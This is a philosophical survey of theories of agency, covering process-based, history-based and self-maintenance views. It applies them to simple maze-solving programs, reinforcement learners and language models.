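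The same holds for mazes, even when passages can close. Suppose a maze has 36 cells joined by 40 passages, each of which may be open or blocked. There are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. A table with a two-bit move for every cell under every combination would take up about 10 terabytes, which fits on a large hard disk. With 100 passages there would be more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and nobody could store the table. So the reply that Block's machine is physically impossible fails for many of the simple tasks used in reinforcement learning research.

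Small domains are also a problem for Block's side. The giant table seems to be missing something because we compare it with a person who understands the conversation. If we compare a table for noughts and crosses with a short program that searches positions, it is less obvious that the table lacks anything worth calling agency.

McDermott's objection is different and allows that the giant table could exist. He assumes that an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's psychology is possible, and that it would be intelligent if she is. Compilers often speed up programs by "unrolling" loops, which means replacing a repeated instruction with written-out copies. A conversation of limited length needs only a limited number of repetitions, so a series of such changes could turn the model into a vast set of "if the judge has typed this, reply with that" rules, equivalent to the table, without altering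 its behaviour at any step. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent.

In the maze, an engineer could run the planning program once from each cell, store the move it chooses, and then delete the search. The resulting table makes the same moves, but it doesn't compare routes, because the program did all the comparing beforehand. The change could be made gradually, but that doesn't show that the table plans, just as removing sand one grain at a time doesn't show that the last grain is a heap. Given McDermott's argument, defenders of the process view still have to explain why it should matter *when* a system's calculations take place.

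They can answer that agency depends on how a system comes to act on a particular occasion. A search run now, in this cell, helps cause the next move, whereas one run last year explains only how the table got its contents. This answer is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already care about present processes.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people care about internal processes. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) taught volunteers a simple programming language and showed them pairs of programs running the same maze. When the programs behaved equally well and could solve about the same number of mazes, 89% of choices in one experiment and 66% in another went to the shorter program. When the programs were equal in speed and length, 62% of choices in both experiments went to the one that could solve more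 mazes.

The volunteers' preference for programs that solve more mazes doesn't support Block, because solving other mazes is also behaviour, and his machine matches an intelligent speaker in both actual and potential behaviour. Their preference for shorter programs is closer to his point, but they were choosing the "better" program, and someone might think shorter code is better without thinking it makes a system more of an agent.

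### Which processes count?

Most accounts of this kind treat predicting the outcomes of actions as central to agency. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* traces this idea in reinforcement learning to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that an organism with a "small scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head. Sutton and Barto set out to build a network with such a model in their early work, and model-free methods became prominent only later.

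In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency takes a range of forms. He argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model of the environment can do something we may reasonably call *acting for reasons*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a similar distinction, noting that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency.

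An example shows why forward search might make this difference. A driver turns left because the turn leads to Cedar Street and Cedar Street is a good place to be. The driver's reason combines a belief about where the turn leads with an assessment of that outcome. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* uses this street to illustrate how a model-based learner represents where each action leads and how much reward is available there. A model-free learner at the same junction has only a value estimate for turning left, which doesn't separate where the turn leads from how good that outcome is.

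The two parts can also change separately, as when Cedar Street closes or the driver no longer needs to go there. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* points out that a system with an internal model can adapt to a new goal without trial and error. People adapt similarly when they learn that a reason no longer applies. Someone could object that reasons are more than predictions with numbers attached, because a person can also ask whether a reason is a good one.

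Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes a more demanding condition for agency. A functional kind is a category whose members work in the same way, whatever they are made of. On this proposal, the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one acted in various ways. Machines can have this ability as well as animals. Butlin, by contrast, treats modelling outcomes as a step beyond minimal agency.

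Q-learning is then a borderline case. It also estimates the values of actions it doesn't choose, so one could call these estimates a very minimal counterfactual model. But a single number for each action doesn't represent any particular outcome, so most people would probably call it a score rather than a model.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it transforms signals, though meeting this condition is not enough to make it one. This excludes systems that only pass a signal on, perhaps amplified, and systems that transform it by a fixed rule. A network with frozen weights would fail this condition even if it went on planning exactly as it did before they were frozen. It is also unclear what counts as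 changing the rule. When a planning program revises its map of a maze, engineers could disagree about whether its rule has changed or the same rule is working on different data.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. By this definition, a planner would still be an agent when it is not planning.

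Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks that no single property is enough for agency. Ngo looks inside systems because they often pursue goals badly, and we will misread a system that makes mistakes if we assume it always takes the best action for its goal. In 2020 Ngo listed six traits that a system can have to different degrees.

| Trait | What it involves | How a system might lack it |
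| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | A question-answerer that considers only plans of a fixed form |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever the outcome |
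| Scale | Taking account of distant and long-term effects | A system concerned only with small, local events |
| Coherence | Being unified in carrying out the plan it judges best | A person torn between two goals |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

Ngo presented the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A calculator probably has none of the traits, while a satellite navigation program that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. A graded list makes it unnecessary to find the exact point where agency begins, but it gives no rule for comparing a system that plans well on a tiny scale with one that plans badly on a large one.

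### Many ways to pursue one goal

Agency could depend on internal processes without every agent having to be built like us. Block makes a similar point about intelligence. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His own view rules out at least one kind of processing, but it doesn't require all intelligent beings to process information in the same way.

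That answers the charge of chauvinism but leaves open which differences matter. A maze program can search forward from its current cell, or it can simulate thousands of random runs and take the first move that did best on average. It can also start at the exit, label every cell with its distance from there, and then keep stepping to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. All three programs use a model of the maze to reach the exit. But once the third has labelled the cells, it only compares a few stored numbers at each step, much as the Q-learning network does.

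Block says that his lookup machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. It can't be just the amount of processing, because he also suggests that a machine that imitated a person by computing the path of every particle in that person's body would be unintelligent, and that would take an immense amount of processing.

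Turner's requirement of an internally represented goal also leaves unclear what counts as representing one. A programmer can point to the line of code in which a planning program stores the reward for the exit. A trained network has no such line, and Ngo asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. A standard that demands something like a line of code may exclude people, while one that accepts any internal state that reliably steers a system towards an outcome may include thermostats.

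Defenders of the process view can describe processes more abstractly, by what a system computes rather than the steps it takes. Davoody Beni's proposal does this, since a system can model outcomes in many ways. But at the most abstract level, all four maze runners compute the shortest route to the exit, so the process view would give the same answers as the behaviour view. Its defenders therefore need a level of description abstract enough to include Martians and detailed enough to exclude lookup tables. Predicting and comparing outcomes is a reasonable candidate, but Block's argument doesn't establish that it is the right one.

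### The verdict on the four maze runners

The planning program has the best claim to agency. Its search meets Turner's criterion and Davoody Beni's, and by Butlin's account the program may even be acting for reasons. Of the traits on Ngo's list, it has some planning and consequentialism, almost no scale, and nothing much like self-awareness. It meets Kagan and colleagues' condition only if it can still revise its own model and that revision counts as a change of rule.

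On the process view, the hand-written table is not an agent, because it only retrieves a move. Neither is the 10-terabyte table that covers every blockage, even though it would handle closed passages as well as any planner. The process view differs here from Dennett's, on which the large table is as much an agent as the planning program.

The Q-learning network compares its actions by their estimated value without predicting where they lead. It therefore doesn't act for reasons and probably isn't an agent in Davoody Beni's sense, although it may still have minimal agency in Butlin's sense. As far as one can tell from its training, the copying network only matches cells to moves.

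Neither verdict on the networks is final, since a description of how a network was trained doesn't reveal everything it computes. Ngo expects that sufficiently advanced systems will end up planning with an implicit model even if their training is model-free, and a network that copies a skilled planner might also learn to plan. If an engineer found the same computation in both networks, a defender of the process view would have to give them the same verdict, even though only one had received a reward.

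## The view that agency depends on how a system was formed

Some philosophers would judge those two networks differently even if their computations were identical, because they hold that whether something is an agent depends partly on how it came to behave as it does. Fred Dretske developed an influential theory of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s, and Butlin bases an account of minimal agency on a revised version of it.

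Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. In Butlin's summary, an output of some type B is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

Suppose a bird explores its surroundings by pecking at things. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird comes to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have formed the habit. Dretske says the state now represents red pellets and amounts to a simple belief that they are there. The bird learned to peck through this correlation, so the belief causes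 the pecking because of what it is about, and the pecking is therefore an action.

Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection, so it is unclear why learning should be necessary. One answer is that too many things would be agents if learning were not required. The scarlet gilia, for example, is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. Butlin finds it unappealing to call the plant an agent, but admits that this does not fully justify requiring learning.

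Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that a system can be an agent only if it has learned. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and Räz claims that a system can make a mechanism its own only by learning. On this account, designers gradually hand over control to an artificial system as it learns. A critic could reply that a newborn foal seems to control its first steps, although it has not learned to walk.

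### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory still counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it gave each category a probability for a given image, and the training algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network. Eventually, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to correlate with pictures of pandas and cause the output "panda". Training preserved the connection between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, so AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions. But Butlin thinks that AlexNet, like a heart, only performs a function and doesn't pursue a goal.

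Someone could defend Dretske by accepting that AlexNet is an agent. Butlin argues against this by citing two differences between AlexNet's training, which was *supervised learning*, and reinforcement learning. AlexNet's feedback specified the correct output for each image, and its outputs had no effect on which image came next. Neither is true of reinforcement learning, so a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to take an action because of the position it will be in afterwards, as the corridor system learned to move right from s1.

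Butlin uses this difference to repair the theory. On the revised theory, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is *sensitive to instrumental value*. A process is sensitive in this way if information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it, and if it works to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

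### Butlin's test cases

| System | Agent? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Yes | Each update uses the next state, so credit passes back to earlier actions |
| Monte Carlo control | Yes | It scores an action by all the reward that followed, which depends on where the action led |
| R-Max | Yes | It learns a model and uses it to look several steps ahead |
| A planner given its model | No | It looks ahead but has learned nothing |
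| A bandit learner | No | It learns, but its outputs don't change the state of its environment |
| A supervised copy of an agent | No | It learned only to match outputs to inputs |
| A reinforcement learning system frozen after training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |

A system that uses Monte Carlo control can learn without representing where its actions lead. It follows a fixed policy for many runs, records the total reward that came after each action in each state, and uses the averages as its value estimates. It then shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates and repeats the process. Suppose that in the corridor, one run goes right from s2 and out of the exit, and another goes left from s2 and then right twice. The first gives a total of 10 for going right, and the second gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 for going left. The policy shifts towards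 going right, although the system never records that going left leads back to s1. Butlin still counts it as an agent because where each action leads affects the totals from which it learns.

A bandit learner has to find the best machine in something like a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different random rates. Its choices don't change the machines, so Butlin says that it has no effects on later inputs to exploit. A good bandit learner sometimes tries a machine that looks worse in order to choose better later, and one could object that this seems instrumental. But the learner only gains information about a fixed situation, whereas Butlin requires it to exploit its effects on the situation itself.

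Butlin excludes the planner because a programmer supplied its knowledge of the environment, which leaves it with little autonomy. An awkward consequence is that if two programs ran the same search through the same map, only the one that had built the map by exploring would be an agent. On the process view, the case for agency would be equally strong for both.

Butlin considers two ways to judge frozen systems. On the first, an agent is something that can *learn* to act for later benefits, so freezing a system ends its agency. On the second, an agent is something that performs actions, which are outputs with the right sort of cause, so a frozen system is still an agent because its past learning still explains its outputs. Butlin prefers the second, which also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

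History matters most clearly in the case of the supervised copy, which learns from the recorded moves of a reinforcement learning system, as the copying network in the maze did. The copy learned its moves, and they have the same instrumental value as the original's. However, its learning algorithm would have worked the same way on moves that led nowhere. The moves were in the training data because they were useful, but the copy's own learning was not sensitive to their usefulness.

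Butlin also uses the comparison between DQN and AlexNet to argue against the process view. Neither network does much reasoning when it produces an output, so it is hard to distinguish them on the basis of present reasoning. But DQN presses a button because of what that tends to lead to over the rest of the game. A defender of the process view could answer that this explains how DQN acquired its habits, and that a habit need not be an action.

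### From functions to goals

An agent's interactions with its surroundings can meet or fall short of a standard, but a glacier's can't. Butlin thinks that a system's history explains where such standards come from, and takes this idea from the *selected-effects* theory of biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, so a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, while one that pumps silently is not.

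Something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea excludes such cases by naming particular processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about outcomes robustly.

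*Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not. Butlin accepts that the analogy between learning and selection is imperfect, but his argument requires only that learning from feedback preserves features of a system because of their effects.

By this standard, many combinations of weights in AlexNet have functions, since training preserved them because they helped it label images correctly. A goal, by contrast, belongs to a whole system, because the whole system is what interacts with an environment over an episode. Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if its feedback includes the next input as well as a reward, it uses information about how inputs relate to later feedback when it changes itself, and these changes tend to bring more reward. When a system meets these conditions, we can explain an individual output by its contribution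 to later success.

A history of this kind may establish that a system has a goal without settling which goal it has. Training linked the maze-running Q-learning network's moves to reaching the exit, ending the run and receiving a reward, which all happened together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar problem for David Papineau's theory that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it, or to favour the ability to form it. A person may want sex but not babies, even if selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies.

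### What follows for language models

In 2022, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. During training, the model's prediction of the next word has no effect on the text that follows. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it was not trained to exploit this. Butlin allows that the model might learn to look ahead at the words likely to come later, but this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word better.

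Butlin later took a less strict view, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, lecture slides on a 2024 paper of his. He treats a chatbot with no further training as a borderline case of agency, because models can pick up patterns within a conversation, perhaps systematically enough to count as learning. He counts chatbots that developers have tuned by reinforcement learning as agents. But because their training scored one response at a time, it made them sensitive to how words contribute to a response, not to how a response contributes to a conversation.

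Butlin also attributes agency to some systems that combine a language model with other software. One simulates a town of 25 characters, storing each character's memories and goals and repeatedly prompting the model for the character's next action. The clearest case is Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts at a task and uses the results when it tries again.

The 2022 criterion fairly clearly implies that a model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps is an agent when it performs them. Suppose a model learns to repair software. It opens a file, reads it, makes a change, runs tests and reads the results, and after perhaps fifty such steps it receives a reward if the tests pass. Each output affects what it reads next, and the reward depends on the whole episode. The training method may make every step of a successful run more probable, so that useful steps stand out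 from useless ones only over many runs. The model would still meet the criterion, because Monte Carlo control also relies on averages over many runs, and Butlin accepts it.

The verdict is less certain for a model that gave only a single response to each prompt in training, because it depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, the model's outputs affect its later inputs, but if the whole response is one output, the model doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and its situation is closer to a bandit learner's. The model that repairs software doesn't have this ambiguity, because the computer replies between outputs.

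Butlin's criterion applies to each output separately. When a language model has been trained by reinforcement learning to repair programs, much of what it writes may still come more from its earlier training on text than from reinforcement learning. It could be performing actions when it runs tests but not when it continues a poem. If developers trained a second model only to reproduce records of the first model's repairs, the second model would not be an agent by this criterion, however many programs it repaired, because it would be a supervised copy.

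### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They add that the test devised by Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does.

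Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

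and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now the experimenters swap the two probabilities for the cheese and let the mouse find out over many trials. Going left now has the 0.7 chance, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

Further experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose the experimenters change the set-up so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments will correctly identify a system's decisions and goals under demanding assumptions. For example, every agent must always choose the best available policy, and the experimenters must be able to change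 any part of the set-up in a way that the agents can take into account.

Whether a system passes this test can depend on where we draw its boundaries. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. If the thermostat's designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, they say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the frozen policy it produces generally is not. Butlin, by contrast, considers the frozen system an agent because of its past training.

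If the creation process counts as part of the system, many systems qualify as agents. The training process that produced AlexNet also seems to qualify, since it would have produced a different classifier if its outputs had been scored differently. Human designers do the adapting for a thermostat, and they were already agents, so it is odd to credit any of it to the thermostat. Reinforcement learning is a better case for including the creation process, because the algorithm finds the new policy without a person having to work it out.

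Kenton and colleagues accept that their classifications depend on which variables a modeller includes. In one common design, an "actor" network chooses actions using the reward predictions of a "critic" network. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, an actor that aims to act on the predictions and a critic that aims to make them accurate. A coarser model of the same system contains one agent that seeks reward.

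### Swampman and his digital relatives

The standard objection to history-based theories is a thought experiment about the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* explains that this "Swampman" would answer questions as thoughtfully as Davidson, and so seems to have mental representations despite having no history of selection. If he walks to the door and opens it, he also seems to be acting. But he has never learned anything, so he is not an agent by Butlin's criterion.

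Butlin accepts this conclusion, at least for the moment when Swampman appears. Swampman would start learning straight away, so his behaviour could gradually come to have the right kind of past. Other defenders say that their theory is about what agency or representation is in the real world, so an imaginary man in a swamp doesn't refute it, just as an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition doesn't refute the claim that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Cao objects that history-based accounts also fit awkwardly with the practice of cognitive scientists, who posit representations freely.

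Real duplicates of software are easy to make, so the reply that Swampman is imaginary is of little use there, whatever its merits for animals. After enough training, the corridor system's four estimates settle at their correct values. An engineer could calculate these values from a plan of the corridor and type them into a second machine. The two machines would then be identical, but by Butlin's criterion only the first would be an agent.

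A defender can say that the machines really do differ in why they move right. The first does so because moving right led to reward in the past, and the second because an engineer solved some equations. Many ordinary categories depend on the past. A forged banknote is not a banknote, even if no test could tell it from a real one. This shows that a category can legitimately depend on history, but not that agency does. We care where a banknote came from because money depends on who issued it. But much of our interest in agents concerns what they will do next, and the two machines will do the same things.

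If learning is switched on in both machines, the second machine's numbers never change, because the typed-in estimates are already correct and every update is zero. Butlin says that learning can preserve features as well as modify them. After some runs, the numbers are still there partly because feedback has confirmed them, and they would have changed if the exit had stopped giving reward. On that reading, the second machine becomes an agent even though its numbers stay the same. Without Butlin's point about preservation, one could conclude that it never becomes an agent, because it never learns anything.

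Copied files raise a different difficulty. If an engineer copies the first machine's numbers to a third machine, it would be strange to call the first an agent but not the third, so a defender will probably say that the copy inherits the original's history. But when a network learns to imitate the first machine's moves, its moves also result from the original's training, and Butlin denies that this network is an agent. The defender needs a reason why copying the numbers passes on agency and copying the moves does not. One possible reason is that the file copy keeps the structure that reward shaped, while the imitator develops a new one.

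### The verdict on the four maze runners

By Butlin's criterion, the Q-learning network and the planning program are agents, but the hand-written table and the copying network are not. The table closely matches Butlin's example of a robot programmed to move efficiently through a specific maze, whose outputs are instrumental but not learned. The copying network doesn't qualify because it was trained by supervised learning. The Q-learning network qualifies even though it has stopped learning and never looks ahead. The planning program qualifies because it explored the maze itself, and would not have qualified if a programmer had given it the map.

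Kenton and colleagues' definition divides the runners differently. If the systems include only the runners as they are now, the planning program is the only one that could be an agent, and only if it can still update its model when its moves start to have different effects. If the systems also include the processes that created the runners, all four qualify as agents, because in a different maze the programmer would have typed different moves, the skilled runner would have left different records for the copying network, and the other two would have learned a different route.

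## The view that an agent must have norms of its own

A person decided that reaching the exit would count as success for the four runners, however those definitions classify them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a system is an agent only if its standard of success comes from the system itself, specifically from what it must do to keep itself going.

### Three conditions

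They start from a description few people would dispute: an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm. They draw three conditions from it.

The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell builds the membrane that separates it from everything else, whereas a desk, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would be another agent, whose boundary would need a further observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually treat a robot as one thing only because its parts are fixed together and a designer judges the whole by how well it does a job.

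The system must also be the source of its activity. This can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't pick out every action either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way for almost the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

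$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment affect each other. The third adds an asymmetry, because the system changes one of the conditions, $p$, during some period $T$. The diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then makes the diver fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

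Finally, the system must regulate its activity by norms of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions, because the person isn't trying to achieve anything by them. An agent can also fail to meet its norms, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
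| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test applies to each interaction separately, so a kitten can fail it while its mother is warming it and pass it when it crawls towards her.

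### Why a bacterium qualifies and a reward-trained system doesn't

A bacterium is a network of chemical processes. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and each would run down without the others. The network therefore has to keep working to exist, and some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone judges them to be. By changing how often its flagella reverse their rotation, a swimming bacterium tends to drift towards food and away from poison, which helps to maintain the network that produces its movements.

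None of this takes much information processing. The bacterium detects only whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, and has no information about its own position. An account that requires an agent to model the outcomes of its actions would probably exclude the bacterium, but Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a prime example of an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three conditions don't mention life. Habits or patterns of brain activity might also form self-sustaining networks, and Barandiaran and colleagues think robots might one day be agents in this way.

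However, they say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only meets norms imposed from outside, such as "optimization according to an externally fixed function". A reward function chosen by engineers fits that description. If the engineers had given the corridor's exit a reward of −10 from the start, the Q-learner would have learned to stay inside as successfully as it learned to leave. Neither outcome would have affected whether the machine continued to exist.

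Putting the reward calculation inside the machine wouldn't make the norm its own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem which regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, is itself an outside constraint. A robot that finds its own charger comes closer to meeting their conditions, since it stops running if it doesn't reach one. But its parts stay intact when the battery runs out, and anyone can restart it, whereas a cell usually falls apart when its metabolism fails.

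### Other doubts about artificial agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also contrast machines with bacteria. In their view, current AI systems work within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives", so their pursuit of goals is more apparent than real. They add that language models don't learn from experience as they go. The first argument conflates fixed objectives with fixed behaviour. A programmer fixes the Q-learner's reward but not its moves, and a bacterium's basic needs are fixed too.

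In a separate argument, Formosa and colleagues say they think full autonomy requires the capacity to examine and revise one's values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. But people raised under oppression still act and pursue goals, so the comparison supports the claim that AI systems lack full autonomy, not that they lack minimal agency.

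In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that some AI systems have minimal agency but argues that their goals belong to people. Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and decide when to suggest a helpline. These are sub-goals that serve the designers' goal of getting people to seek help. Popa's main concern is that leaving the designers' goals out of the description can make it look as if nobody is responsible when the program fails.

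Popa takes the idea of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues but uses only their initial description, which requires a goal or norm without specifying where it comes from. Their full definition requires the norm to come from the system itself, so they would reject Popa's conclusion that a system can be a minimal agent while pursuing someone else's goal.

Wong's more modest complaint, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), is that AI researchers assume without argument that their systems can act. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents. Wong separates the question of which of a system's outputs are actions from the prior question of whether the system can act at all. An output that a machine produces through learning differs from one caused by a faulty circuit, but that difference doesn't prove that the first output is an action.

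Wong doesn't deny that AI systems can be agents. Reinforcement learning, Wong writes, would appear to show that ChatGPT has goals of its own "in some sense". Wong hesitated partly because the chatbot did poorly on tests of abstract reasoning, and later models may do better. But Wong's methodological point, that we need evidence about both behaviour and internal organisation, doesn't depend on those results. Wong thinks we would withdraw a claim of agency based on behaviour if we found nothing inside the system to support it.

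In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and sometimes to things, as part of holding them to account. They think it is a mistake to look for agency inside an individual system. An agent in their sense has some control over its behaviour, and others can praise or blame it, recognise its right to do something, or hold it to a duty. All six definitions of "agent" that they examined from 1990s AI research mentioned some kind of control, but only one included any form of accountability.

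Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of an AI agent whether they would blame it for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, people have not yet made the system an agent in the full social sense. Self-driving cars come closer, since California has both granted and withdrawn permission for them to operate. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies have a motive to call their products agents, because the label can shift blame away from the companies.

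This is a plausible account of who is responsible for what, but it doesn't fit minimal agency well. A cat acts when it stalks a bird, although nobody holds it to a duty. The account also faces the regress argument of Barandiaran and colleagues, because those who grant agency must presumably be agents already. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the members of a community grant agency to each other.

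### Is a goal from outside someone else's goal?

Barandiaran and colleagues, Formosa and colleagues, and Popa all rely on some version of the premise that a goal given from outside is not the system's own. As it stands, the premise excludes too much, because it implies that a hungry cat looking for food is not pursuing a goal of its own. Natural selection shaped the cat's hunger before the cat was born, much as an engineer chooses a reward function before training begins.

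Popa contrasts traits produced by natural selection, which only look as if someone designed them for a purpose, with AI systems, which someone really did design for one. But people have also shaped animals' drives on purpose. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, and we still say that the dog wants to herd, even though the shepherd keeps it for a purpose.

Barandiaran and colleagues would answer instead that an animal's drives help to keep it in existence. The two answers conflict in the case of an artificial cell. Suppose scientists build a cell to clean up pollution, and it feeds, repairs itself and swims towards sugar. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the cell is an agent whoever made it, because it will die if it doesn't find food. Popa holds that the aims of the research project would explain how such an organism behaves, and even why it reproduces. Since the cell could be chemically identical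 to a natural one, self-maintenance seems a better basis than the scientists' plans for deciding whether its goals are its own.

Requiring self-maintenance also creates difficulties. A Pacific salmon swims hundreds of miles upriver, spawns and dies. The journey doesn't keep the salmon alive, but it is hard to deny that it is doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that their definition requires only that an action help maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system, and that a self-sustaining habit or pattern of activity could be one of them.

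Once habits count, though, learning machines are harder to exclude, because reward sustains the corridor system's habit of going right during training. Barandiaran and colleagues could best answer that nothing else in the machine depends on the habit, so there is no network of processes that keep each other going. Answering that the reward rule still comes from outside would only repeat the premise in dispute. Their case is even stronger for a frozen system, whose habits no longer depend on reward.

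A third possible difference is that some natural agents can change their ultimate goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* notes that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, leaving the systems to form only plans and sub-goals, but that the general idea of agency doesn't require this. The ability to revise one's goals may matter a great deal for human autonomy, but it can't be what makes a bacterium an agent, because a bacterium presumably can't reconsider whether to seek food.

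So the best case for a difference rests on self-maintenance rather than on who set the goal. Self-maintenance gives a good reason to doubt that anything matters *to* the corridor system, which loses nothing by failing, but a weaker reason to deny that the system acts. The example of tremors supports the claim that an action must be subject to some norm, but not the claim that the norm must come from the agent's need to maintain itself. Tremors don't serve any goal, whereas the Q-learner's moves at least appear to serve one.

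### Five dimensions in place of a yes or no

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes describing a system's agency as a profile on five dimensions. Dung argues that a definition of agency should not exclude artificial systems for their origin or material, because then a machine that worked and behaved exactly as a person does might not count as an agent.

The dimensions can vary separately. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has very little direct effect on the world but can still plan and act for reasons. Dung says one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule, like Ngo's list of traits, leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

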